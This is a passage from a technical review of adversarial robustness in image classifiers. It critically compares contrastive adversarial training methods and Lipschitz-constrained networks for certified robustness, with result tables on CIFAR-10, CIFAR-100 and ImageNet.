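2. Run ten-step PGD on the original and on one of the altered views. Each step moves the pixels so that the view's features go away from the clean pictures of its own class and towards those of other classes.
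3. Compute L_clean on the clean views and L_AFA on the perturbed ones, and update the extractor and its projection head on the weighted sum. The update pulls each perturbed view back towards the clean pictures of its class.
4. After 400 epochs, discard the projection head, freeze the extractor and train a linear head on it with ordinary PGD adversarial training for five epochs.

The attack in the last stage still changes pixels, but only the head is trained at that point, so the extractor must already separate attacked pictures by class. When Park and colleagues set the weight of L_AFA to zero, so that the extractor was trained without adversarial examples, the finished classifier was 31.51% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 0% accurate under PGD. Training the head on adversarial examples therefore could not make up for leaving them out of the extractor's training.

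They also varied the attack and the comparison images. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 with 20-step PGD at 8/255. All their experiments below use a ResNet-18 unless another network is named.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on cross-entropy, contrastive loss as an extra term | 84.46% | 41.42% |
| Attack on the contrastive loss, all pictures perturbed | 87.6% | 43.04% |
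| L_AFA alone | 90.94% | 54.07% |
| L_AFA and L_clean | 91.01% | 57.77% |

Replacing the perturbed comparison images (second row) with clean ones (third row) adds 11 points under attack. Adding L_clean gives another 3.7 points. The first row is harder to compare because that network was trained from scratch for 100 epochs with no separate pre-training.

After ordinary supervised contrastive training, the smallest distance in feature space between a test picture and a training picture of another class was 3.55 for clean test pictures and 1.45 for attacked ones. With AFA, the distances were 3.67 and 3.26, so the classes stayed almost as far apart under attack. These are minimum distances, though, and each may depend on a single pair of pictures.

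### The pre-training results and their baselines

Park and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent. AWP is the adversarial weight perturbation described above.

| Training method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.87 | 75.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Supervised contrastive | 93.44 | 65.99 | 17.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
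| PGD adversarial training | 83.77 | 57.69 | 49.18 | 25.78 | 38.15 | 14.57 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.84 | 57.04 | 51.23 | 28.25 | 40.03 | 15.58 |
| AWP | 80.40 | – | 54.71 | – | 49.57 | – |
| AdvCL | 80.24 | 58.4 | 53.93 | 29.86 | 41.08 | 16.83 |
| AFA | 91.01 | 66.14 | 57.77 | 29.97 | 52.05 | 19.02 |

AFA's clean accuracy is 1.86 points lower than that of cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and 8.91 points lower on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it beats TRADES by 10.2 points on clean images and 12.0 under AutoAttack. That would be remarkable, since Waseda and colleagues, whose method was designed to preserve clean accuracy, reached 87.82% on clean images and 49.02% under AutoAttack with the same type of network.

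The TRADES baseline looks weak. Waseda and colleagues retrained TRADES on a ResNet-18 at the same budget and measured 48.54% under AutoAttack, 8.5 points more than Park and colleagues did. AFA's lead over that figure is only 3.5 points. AFA may have no lead on CIFAR-100, where it reaches 19.02%, while *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 23.78% for plain ten-step PGD training on what appears to be a similar network. These comparisons are between results from different papers, so they can't rank the methods, but they do show that the baselines in the table could be stronger.

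The clean accuracy of 91.01% is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of ways to choose the views, Park and colleagues list the standard AFA configuration with 88.93% clean accuracy and 57.68% under PGD. That clean accuracy would be 3.94 points below that of cross-entropy. Their analysis of the features also conflicts with the 91.01% figure. They report that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the training picture with the closest features, agreed with the AFA network on 95.34% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. If the network was right on 91.01%, the nearest-neighbour classifier must have been right on at least 86.35%, but they give its accuracy as 82.95%. The numbers probably come from different training runs, in which case the variation between runs is larger than some of the differences discussed here.

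A contrastive network's accuracy under PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness. Park and colleagues write that AFA's accuracy improved as they gave PGD more iterations. A longer search should find at least as many adversarial examples, so PGD wasn't working properly on this network. AutoAttack did find more, lowering accuracy from 57.77% to 52.05%. The gap was larger for the network trained with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss, which kept 17.90% accuracy under PGD and almost none under AutoAttack.

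Park and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method that maximises the AFA loss. It succeeded on 28.99% of pictures, while ordinary PGD succeeded on 42.23%. The lower rate is weak evidence of AFA's robustness, since an attacker would use PGD instead. The attack on the AFA loss does not take the classification head into account, and many pictures whose features it moves stay on the correct side of the class boundary.

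Longer training doesn't by itself explain AFA's lead, but it adds to the computation AFA requires. AFA pre-training attacks two views of each image for 400 epochs, while the TRADES baseline attacks one for 76 epochs, so AFA uses about ten times as many adversarial examples before its linear head is trained.

### Pre-training without labels

Fan and colleagues designed AdvCL to learn robust features from unlabelled images and to preserve that robustness when an ordinary linear head is later trained without adversarial examples. Earlier self-supervised methods relied on adversarial training in this second stage, often of the whole network, which makes the pre-training less useful.

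Their loss compares four views of each picture:

- Two views are the usual random crops and colour changes.
- The third is the original picture plus a perturbation that PGD chooses to raise the contrastive loss. Earlier methods had perturbed the crops. Fan and colleagues perturb the whole picture because that is what an attacker will do at test time.
- The fourth holds only the picture's fine detail. A Fourier transform splits the picture into slow and fast changes of brightness across the image, and the method removes the slow ones. Attacks tend to concentrate on the fast changes.

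The self-supervised loss still pushes views of one picture away from views of every other picture, including those of the same class. To counter this, Fan and colleagues group the pictures by the features of another network, pretrained on ImageNet, and also train the extractor to predict these groups as pseudo-labels. This adds some of the class information that the self-supervised loss lacks, though a group may not match a class.

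With an ordinary linear head on a ResNet-18, AdvCL's reported gains over earlier self-supervised methods are 3.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.45 on CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack at 8/255. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the whole AdvCL network with TRADES, it was only about one point ahead of TRADES alone on each dataset. A later variant, A-InfoNCE, which treats positives and negatives differently, added 3.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.24 under AutoAttack. AFA's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was more than ten points higher than that of either method. Labels are probably one reason, but AFA also used a different second stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) covers the intermediate case, where only some of the images have labels.

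### The ratio of two distances

Bui and colleagues started from a measurement. For each picture in a batch they took the average cosine distance between its features and those of the other pictures in its class, both clean and perturbed. They did the same for pictures of other classes, then divided:

ratio = average within-class distance / average between-class distance.

A low ratio means that classes stay compact and separate even when some of their members are under attack. The distance within a class is not informative on its own. Adversarial training made it much smaller than ordinary training did, but also brought different classes closer together. The ratio was still lower because the first effect was stronger.

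Accuracy under attack rose as the ratio fell, both during training and across attacks of different strengths. Part of this is unavoidable, because a stronger attack moves features further and also causes more errors, so it is more useful to compare training methods under a fixed attack. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.64 after plain adversarial training, 0.63 with an earlier compactness method called ADR, and 0.49 with the contrastive loss. Accuracy under PGD was 48.1%, 51.5% and 52.7%. Methods with lower ratios were more accurate, but ADR gained 3.4 points with almost no change in the ratio, and the contrastive loss added only 1.2 more with a much lower one, so the ratio seems to be at best a rough guide to accuracy under attack.

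The training method ASCL generates one perturbed copy of each picture with an ordinary attack. Its loss is the cross-entropy on clean and perturbed pictures, plus the supervised contrastive loss on the features (weight 1 by default) and the TRADES divergence between the predictions for each clean picture and its perturbed copy (weight 2 by default).

Bui and colleagues apply the contrastive loss directly to the features that enter the head. Adding a projection head with a single linear layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.9% to 41.3%, but one with two layers and a nonlinearity between them lowered it to 39.7%. They attribute the drop to the fact that classes that are compact after a nonlinear projection needn't be compact in the features before it.

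A second version, called Leaked-ASCL, compares each anchor with fewer pictures. It uses a same-class picture as a positive, or a picture from another class as a negative, only if the network currently predicts the same label for it as for the anchor. By the end of training, this left an average of 11.3 positives and 14.3 negatives per anchor, down from 26.4 and 228.6. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 40.9% to 42.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.5%.

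### The gain over a well-tuned TRADES baseline

Since ASCL contains the TRADES divergence, its lead over plain adversarial training doesn't measure what the contrastive loss contributes. The supplement by Bui and colleagues makes a cleaner comparison possible, because it varies the two weights separately:

| Divergence weight | Contrastive weight | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
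| 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 48.1% | 36.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 80.1% | 46.5% | 34.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 77.4% | 50.6% | 38.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 75.4% | 53.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 76.4% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 73.3% | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 71.2% | 55.0% | 43.1% |

Without the divergence, the contrastive loss makes the network less robust. Park and colleagues also found this. When they attacked the cross-entropy loss and added a contrastive loss to training, their network scored 41.42% under PGD, compared with 49.18% for their plain adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose in both cases. The contrastive loss separates the classes better, but on its own it doesn't keep the prediction for a perturbed image as close to the prediction for the clean one as the divergence does.

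At a divergence weight of 2, adding the contrastive loss raises clean accuracy by 1.0 point and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9, but lowers accuracy under PGD by 0.3. In the main ablation by Bui and colleagues, the AutoAttack gain appears three times as large, from 38.2% to 40.9%, because the network without the contrastive loss has a divergence weight of only 1. They ran AutoAttack on just 1,000 images, so 0.9 points is nine images, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Their PGD results use all 10,000 images.

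Comparing networks at equal clean accuracy is fairer. Without a contrastive loss, interpolating between the results for divergence weights of 1 and 2 gives about 51.8% accuracy under PGD at a clean accuracy of 76.4%. ASCL reaches 52.7% at that clean accuracy, 0.9 points higher. Leaked-ASCL reaches 53.7% at a clean accuracy of 75.5%, about 0.8 points above the interpolated value there. Under AutoAttack, which was run on a tenth of the images, both lead by about two points by the same calculation.

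Bui and colleagues also added ASCL to TRADES. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.3% to 40.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 72.5%. A larger weight on the divergence term also increases robustness with a similar loss of clean accuracy, and ASCL includes its own divergence term, so this experiment doesn't show that the contrastive loss was responsible for the gain in robustness.

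The second version of AFA meets a much stronger baseline. Park and colleagues took the recipe of Wang and colleagues, which trains with TRADES on pictures from a diffusion model, and added the AFA objective with a weight of 0.1. Each update runs two attacks, one that raises the TRADES divergence on the original pictures and one that raises the AFA loss on the altered views. Both methods trained a WideResNet-28-10 with one million generated pictures, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs:

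| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with generated pictures | 90.91% | 64.18% | 63.07% |
| The same with AFA | 91.79% | 64.31% | 62.94% |

The 12-point lead under AutoAttack has become a deficit of 0.13 points, or 13 pictures out of 10,000. The only remaining advantage is 0.88 points of clean accuracy, which may not be due to the loss alone because the two runs used different learning rates and different penalties on large weights. The paper's abstract describes the combination as state-of-the-art in accuracy and robustness, but under AutoAttack it only matches its baseline.

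Ghofrani and colleagues offer a possible reason why the choice of loss makes so little difference in adversarial training. When they repeated their comparison of cross-entropy, supervised contrastive and self-supervised training with adversarial examples, the networks' internal representations became more similar across losses. The large differences between clean and attacked activations seen after standard training also shrank. If the adversarial examples largely determine which features a network learns, changing the loss can't have much effect. However, similar representations don't guarantee equal robustness. Ghofrani and colleagues associate closer clean and attacked representations with greater robustness, especially near the end of the network, but in the experiments of Waseda and colleagues the network with the closest features was not the most robust.

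## Lipschitz constraints on the whole network

A Lipschitz constraint makes it possible to prove that a network is robust, whereas adversarial training provides no proof, with or without a contrastive loss. The constraint caps how fast the class scores can change as the picture changes. If one class leads the others by a wide enough margin, it must therefore keep its lead for every picture within a known distance of the original.

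### From margin to certified radius

A network f is L-Lipschitz in the l2 norm if, for all pictures x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose class y has the highest score at x, and let j be any other class. The lead of y over j is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That second vector has length √2. A perturbation δ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖, so it changes the lead by at most

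√2 · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

The smallest lead over any other class is the margin M(x). No class can overtake y as long as √2 · L · ‖δ‖ stays below M(x), so the decision cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

M(x) / (√2 · L).

If a network has L = 1 and a picture has a margin of 0.3, the certified radius is 0.3/1.414 = 0.212. In the worst case, a perturbation of that length lowers the top score by 0.15 and raises the runner-up by 0.15, which closes the gap. The radius is large enough for a budget of 36/255, or 0.141, but not for 72/255, or 0.282. To be certified at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, a picture needs margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 respectively.

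The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the certificate for general p-norms. In the l-infinity norm, the factor √2 becomes 2, if L is also measured in that norm. Nearly all the networks below bound L in l2, so their certificates are for l2 budgets.

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of margin to L. Dividing every score by 10 makes both the margin and L ten times smaller, so the radius stays the same. A large margin alone is therefore no evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 picture, and it drops from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The margin falls by at least 146 per unit of distance, so L must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network has far smaller scores, but its certified radius for the same picture is about 0.24.

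The certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It equals that distance only if the margin falls at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the nearest boundary point.

### Why multiplying layer constants gives a loose bound

If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore an upper bound on L for the whole network. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. This is the spectral norm of W, which equals its largest singular value. ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a constant of 1.

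This bound is tight only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.5, while the second layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 3, so the bound is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by only 1.5. The error compounds with depth, so if each of 20 layers makes the bound 1.5 times too large, the product is about 3,300 times too large and every certified radius is 3,300 times too small.

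Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but there are tighter bounds than the product of its layers' constants. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) explains that the product treats ReLU like any other function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and ignores that its slope always lies between 0 and 1. LipSDP, a method based on convex optimisation, uses this fact to obtain a smaller bound.

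Even the exact Lipschitz constant would certify few pictures for an ordinary network, because its decision boundary is close to most of them. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that had 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, so no method of proof could certify more than 0.28% of the test pictures at that budget. Training has to give the network both a tight bound and large margins.

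### Penalties and spectral normalisation

The simplest way to limit the layer constants is to add a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, an early example, use

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm sums the squared entries. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, meaning that all its singular values equal 1. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a chain of such matrices has a constant of exactly 1 and the product bound loses nothing on the linear layers.

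But the orthogonality penalty competes with the classification loss, so training ends with weight matrices that are only close to orthogonal. Small excesses in spectral norm compound across layers. If 20 layers each have a spectral norm of 1.05, the product is 2.65, and radii certified by assuming L = 1 are 2.65 times larger than the bound supports. Penalizing the slope at sampled images gives no bound, because the slope may be steeper elsewhere.

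Spectral normalisation builds the constraint into the layer by replacing W with W/‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Computing this norm exactly at every step would be slow, so implementations use the power method. Starting from a random vector u, the method repeats

v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, u = Wv / ‖Wv‖,

and estimates the norm as uᵀWv. As Prach, Brau and colleagues (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, explain, the weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough if the next step starts from the stored u.

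The power method approaches the true norm from below, but a proof needs an upper bound. If the estimate is too low, the network's real Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 and the certified radii are too large. For certification, Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

Spectral normalisation also shrinks directions that did not need shrinking. A layer with singular values 3, 1 and 0.5 ends up with 1, 0.33 and 0.17. After ten such layers, a difference between two pictures that lies in the second direction each time has almost vanished, and so has the margin. The bound still holds, but the network's scores change much less than it permits. This is the main reason later designs push every singular value towards 1.

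### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

Most recent methods train an unconstrained parameter matrix and convert it into a weight matrix whose singular values are at most 1. The optimiser can then change the parameters in any way without breaking the constraint. The methods differ in how they convert the parameter matrix into the weight matrix.

*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) introduced AOL, which only rescales columns. For a parameter matrix P, the weight matrix is W = PD, where D is diagonal with entries

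Dᵢᵢ = ( Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ )^(−1/2).

The sum adds the squared length of column i to the absolute values of its dot products with the other columns. Take two columns of length 1 whose dot product is 0.6. Each sum is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so AOL divides both columns by √1.6. The singular values of P are √1.6 and √0.4, and those of W are 1 and 0.5. If the columns are orthogonal, AOL scales each to length 1 and W is orthogonal. The bound of 1 holds for any P, but when columns are not orthogonal, W can shrink some inputs more than the bound requires. Training can reduce this extra shrinkage by making the columns less alike.

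Other methods aim for exact orthogonality. The Björck-Bowie iteration replaces a matrix A by

A · ( I + ½(I − AᵀA) ),

which sends a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, turns any skew-symmetric matrix A (one with Aᵀ = −A) into an orthogonal one in a single calculation.

Convolutional layers are harder to constrain. A convolution applies one small kernel at every position in the image, but its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the large matrix for the whole operation. For 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, that matrix is 65,536 × 65,536. Making the kernel orthogonal doesn't make the large matrix orthogonal, because the patches it is applied to overlap.

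There are several solutions:

- BCOP builds a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 smaller matrices, each made orthogonal by the Björck-Bowie iteration.
- SOC uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution, which is orthogonal. It approximates the infinite series x + Lx + L²x/2! + … by five terms in training and twelve afterwards, where L here stands for the convolution.
- Cayley and LOT layers use a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency. They make each of these matrices orthogonal, LOT by computing V(VᵀV)^(−1/2).
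- AOL calculates its column sums directly from the kernel.

A further group builds the activation into the layer. The convex potential layer, or CPL, computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is usually ReLU. The one-dimensional case shows why its constant is at most 1. If the unit is off, the slope is 1. If it is on, the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. SLL, introduced in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces ‖W‖² in this formula with a diagonal rescaling like AOL's, so it needs no power method. The same paper shows that spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL all satisfy one common matrix condition.

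*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) proposes another family of layers, but in one of its overall rankings, Sandwich layers from 2023, which place an activation between two constrained matrices, ranked above the new ones. Sandwich layers had an average rank of 2.0, the better LDLT version 2.7, and orthogonal and SLL layers 3.4 each.

### LipNeXt and its optimiser

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) enforces the constraint in the optimiser rather than in the layer. The weight matrices start orthogonal, and each update multiplies a matrix by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix derived from the gradient. Since exp(A) is a rotation, the product is also orthogonal. For very small updates, the optimiser approximates exp(A) by I + A + A²/2. The approximation errors accumulate, so it resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch.

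This works for square matrices but not directly for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image, with or without flipping its sign. Their network therefore has no learned convolutions. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and rotates them back. This mixes information from neighbouring pixels without stretching distances.

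Most large models are transformers, whose attention layers would not have worked here. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Activations that preserve distances

ReLU satisfies the constraint but does not use all of the permitted change. It maps every negative input to zero, which removes the differences between those inputs and makes the unit's gradient zero for them in the backward pass. A stack of such layers may have a true constant far below 1, which means smaller margins for the same certificate.

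GroupSort avoids this by sorting its inputs. Its most common form, MaxMin, takes pairs of values and outputs the larger one first, so (−2, 3) becomes (3, −2). This only reorders the values, so the gradient passes back with its length unchanged. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which also preserves the gradient's length. Applying the absolute value to half the channels can reproduce MaxMin exactly if orthogonal matrices come before and after this step.

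ReLU is suitable in some designs. In the one-dimensional CPL example, the layer subtracts the ReLU term from its input, so the slope is always 1 or −1 and the gradient keeps its magnitude. Even so, Prach and colleagues found that CPL and SLL performed better when their layers alternated with MaxMin.

### A loss that asks for margin

A network can satisfy the Lipschitz constraint and still have useless certificates, because the constraint alone does not make its margins large. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards larger margins, but it distributes that reward badly when the scores are small.

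With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on a picture with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m/t)), where the temperature t divides the scores and is normally 1. At t = 1, raising a margin of 0.6 lowers the loss 71% as fast as raising a margin of 0, exactly on the boundary, so training spends much of its effort on pictures that are already certified at 108/255. At t = 0.25 the figure is only 17%, so training concentrates on the pictures that the network might get wrong.

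In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) study the extreme of the first case, where the temperature is so high that minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the average margin, with misclassified pictures given negative margins. They prove that the resulting classifier can be almost as inaccurate as guessing, even when the classes do not overlap. A few pictures far from the boundary can raise the average so much that maximising it leaves many others misclassified.

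At the opposite extreme, a very low temperature gives high accuracy on clean images but lets training stop caring about a picture once it is slightly on the correct side. The usual remedy is an offset, which the network must overcome before the loss treats a picture as correctly classified:

loss = t · cross-entropy( (f(x) − m·e_y)/t, y ).

Here m is the offset, and e_y is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting m from the correct score makes the task harder, and this is done only during training. With m = √2 · L · ε, the correct class still has the highest score after the subtraction exactly when the picture is certified at ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, this gives m = 0.20. A picture with a margin of 0.3 is then left with 0.1. At t = 0.25, its probability in a two-class problem drops from 77% to 60%, so training continues to increase the margin. Prach and colleagues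 use twice this offset to leave some room for test pictures, whose margins tend to be smaller than those of training pictures.

GloRo instead adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. This class scores highest whenever the certificate is too small, so training with cross-entropy on the enlarged list of classes works directly towards certified accuracy. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) developed the idea into the EMMA loss and introduced LiResNet, a network of linear residual blocks. In EMMA, the offset depends on which class is the runner-up for the current picture, so training aims for the large radius against that class rather than equally against all of them. The 2025 network BRONet uses a loss that reduces the reward for pictures whose margins already comfortably exceed the target.

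### Letting calibration choose L

Dividing the scores by t has the same effect on the loss as multiplying L by 1/t. A 1-Lipschitz network trained at t = 0.25 is equivalent to a 4-Lipschitz network trained at the default temperature. Someone still has to choose t or L, and Chiron and colleagues do so by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the pictures to which it assigns a probability of 80%.

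Their method, LiST, holds back 10% of the training pictures. After each epoch it finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on those pictures, then sets

new L = L / T.

The constraint tightens when the network is overconfident, which puts T above 1, and loosens when it is underconfident. Applying T during training changes what the network learns, whereas applying it afterwards would rescale the margin and L together and leave every certified radius unchanged. On CIFAR-10, L rose at first, then fell and settled near 34.7. Starting values between 0.01 and 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. LiST then fixes L and continues training with the held-out images included.

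The table compares this with training at fixed values of L. All networks are ResNet-18s. The calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 23.02% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 13.46% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 3.21% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 1.60% |
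| L = 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 5.51% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59% | 34.52% | 0.79% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 63.06% | 1.17% |

Loosening the constraint from L = 1 to L = 4 improves both clean and certified accuracy, because at L = 1 the network is too inaccurate to certify many pictures correctly. Above L = 4, clean accuracy rises slowly while certified accuracy falls sharply. The calibrated value of L is well above 4. LiST without an offset has 8 points more clean accuracy than the network at L = 4 but 28 points less certified accuracy, so it is a poor choice for someone who wants certificates.

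With an offset of 3, LiST has slightly higher certified accuracy than a network with L fixed at 4, and its probabilities are much better calibrated. The user no longer has to search for L but still has to choose the offset. The fixed-L rows don't include results for different offsets, so it is unclear from them whether adjusting L during training makes a network more robust than a well-chosen fixed L would.

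The 34.52% figure is uncertain. In a second experiment with no offset and all 50,000 training pictures, Chiron and colleagues report 25.78% at the same radius. Random variation probably doesn't explain the difference, because three runs behind the first figure varied by less than two points. The lower figure fits the table better, because L = 34.7 is slightly looser than L = 32, which certified 30.83%.

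### Certified accuracy at three radii

Hu and colleagues collected published CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without generated pictures and added their own:

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC-20 | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| CPL XL | 236M | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
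| AOL Large | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The ranking depends on the radius. The larger LipNeXt leads AOL by 9.2 points at 36/255 and trails it by 5.7 at 108/255. AOL classifies only 71.6% of the pictures correctly, the lowest share in the table, but at 108/255 it certifies more than two thirds of those it gets right, compared with about half for the larger LipNeXt.

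The layer itself may not explain these differences, because the networks come from different papers, with different losses and training times. A larger offset or a higher temperature also gives more certificates at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the pattern is similar but weaker. The larger LipNeXt reaches 57.4% clean accuracy and 44.1%, 31.9% and 22.2% certified accuracy at the three radii, while SLL reaches 47.8% clean accuracy and 36.7%, 28.3% and 22.2% certified accuracy.

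Enlarging LipNeXt on the original training pictures raised clean accuracy but eventually lowered certified accuracy. The last two rows already show this at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute it to robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues had found in adversarial training, and respond in the same way as Wang and colleagues did, by adding pictures from a diffusion model. Certified accuracy then rose with size as well:

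| Trained with generated pictures | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 83M | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| LOT | 59M | 85.7% | 76.4% | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| Cayley | 68M | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| SOC | 83M | 86.6% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 54.1% |
| BRONet's layer | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
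| LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Every network in this table certifies more pictures at 108/255 than AOL did, and has clean accuracy at least 14 points higher. The first five rows are within two points of one another at 36/255, whereas Cayley's result rose by 16.3 points between the two tables. Better data and training seem to matter far more than the choice of layer, although the Cayley networks also differ in size and probably in architecture.

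Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. The training set must therefore grow exponentially for certified accuracy to rise steadily.

### ImageNet

Lipschitz networks have long performed poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt separately for two l2 budgets, 36/255 and 1. The larger budget is common in randomised smoothing, a rival method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. That method's guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

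| Network | Weights | Budget | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86M | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated pictures | 86M | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51M | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

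At a budget of 1, the gain is large in both clean and certified accuracy. At 36/255, the paper claims a 3-point improvement over earlier work, but LipNeXt leads BRONet trained with generated pictures by only half a point, and its network is more than 20 times as large. LipNeXt used no generated pictures here, so adding them might widen its lead.

Hu and colleagues describe the gains from size as non-saturating, but their tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a budget of 1 support this only for width. Quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers added 3.8 points, but going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6, and the network with 64 layers was marginally better than the one with 128.

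### Seven layers under the same training

Prach and colleagues compared the layer constructions more fairly. They put seven kinds of layer into the same convolutional architecture and trained each network for 24 hours on one processor, with the same loss and optimiser. For each combination of layer, dataset and network size, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight penalty and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on held-out pictures. The networks had from 1.5 million to 100 million weights. The table gives each layer's best result over all sizes on the CIFAR datasets, Imagenette and Tiny ImageNet (small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes).

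| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
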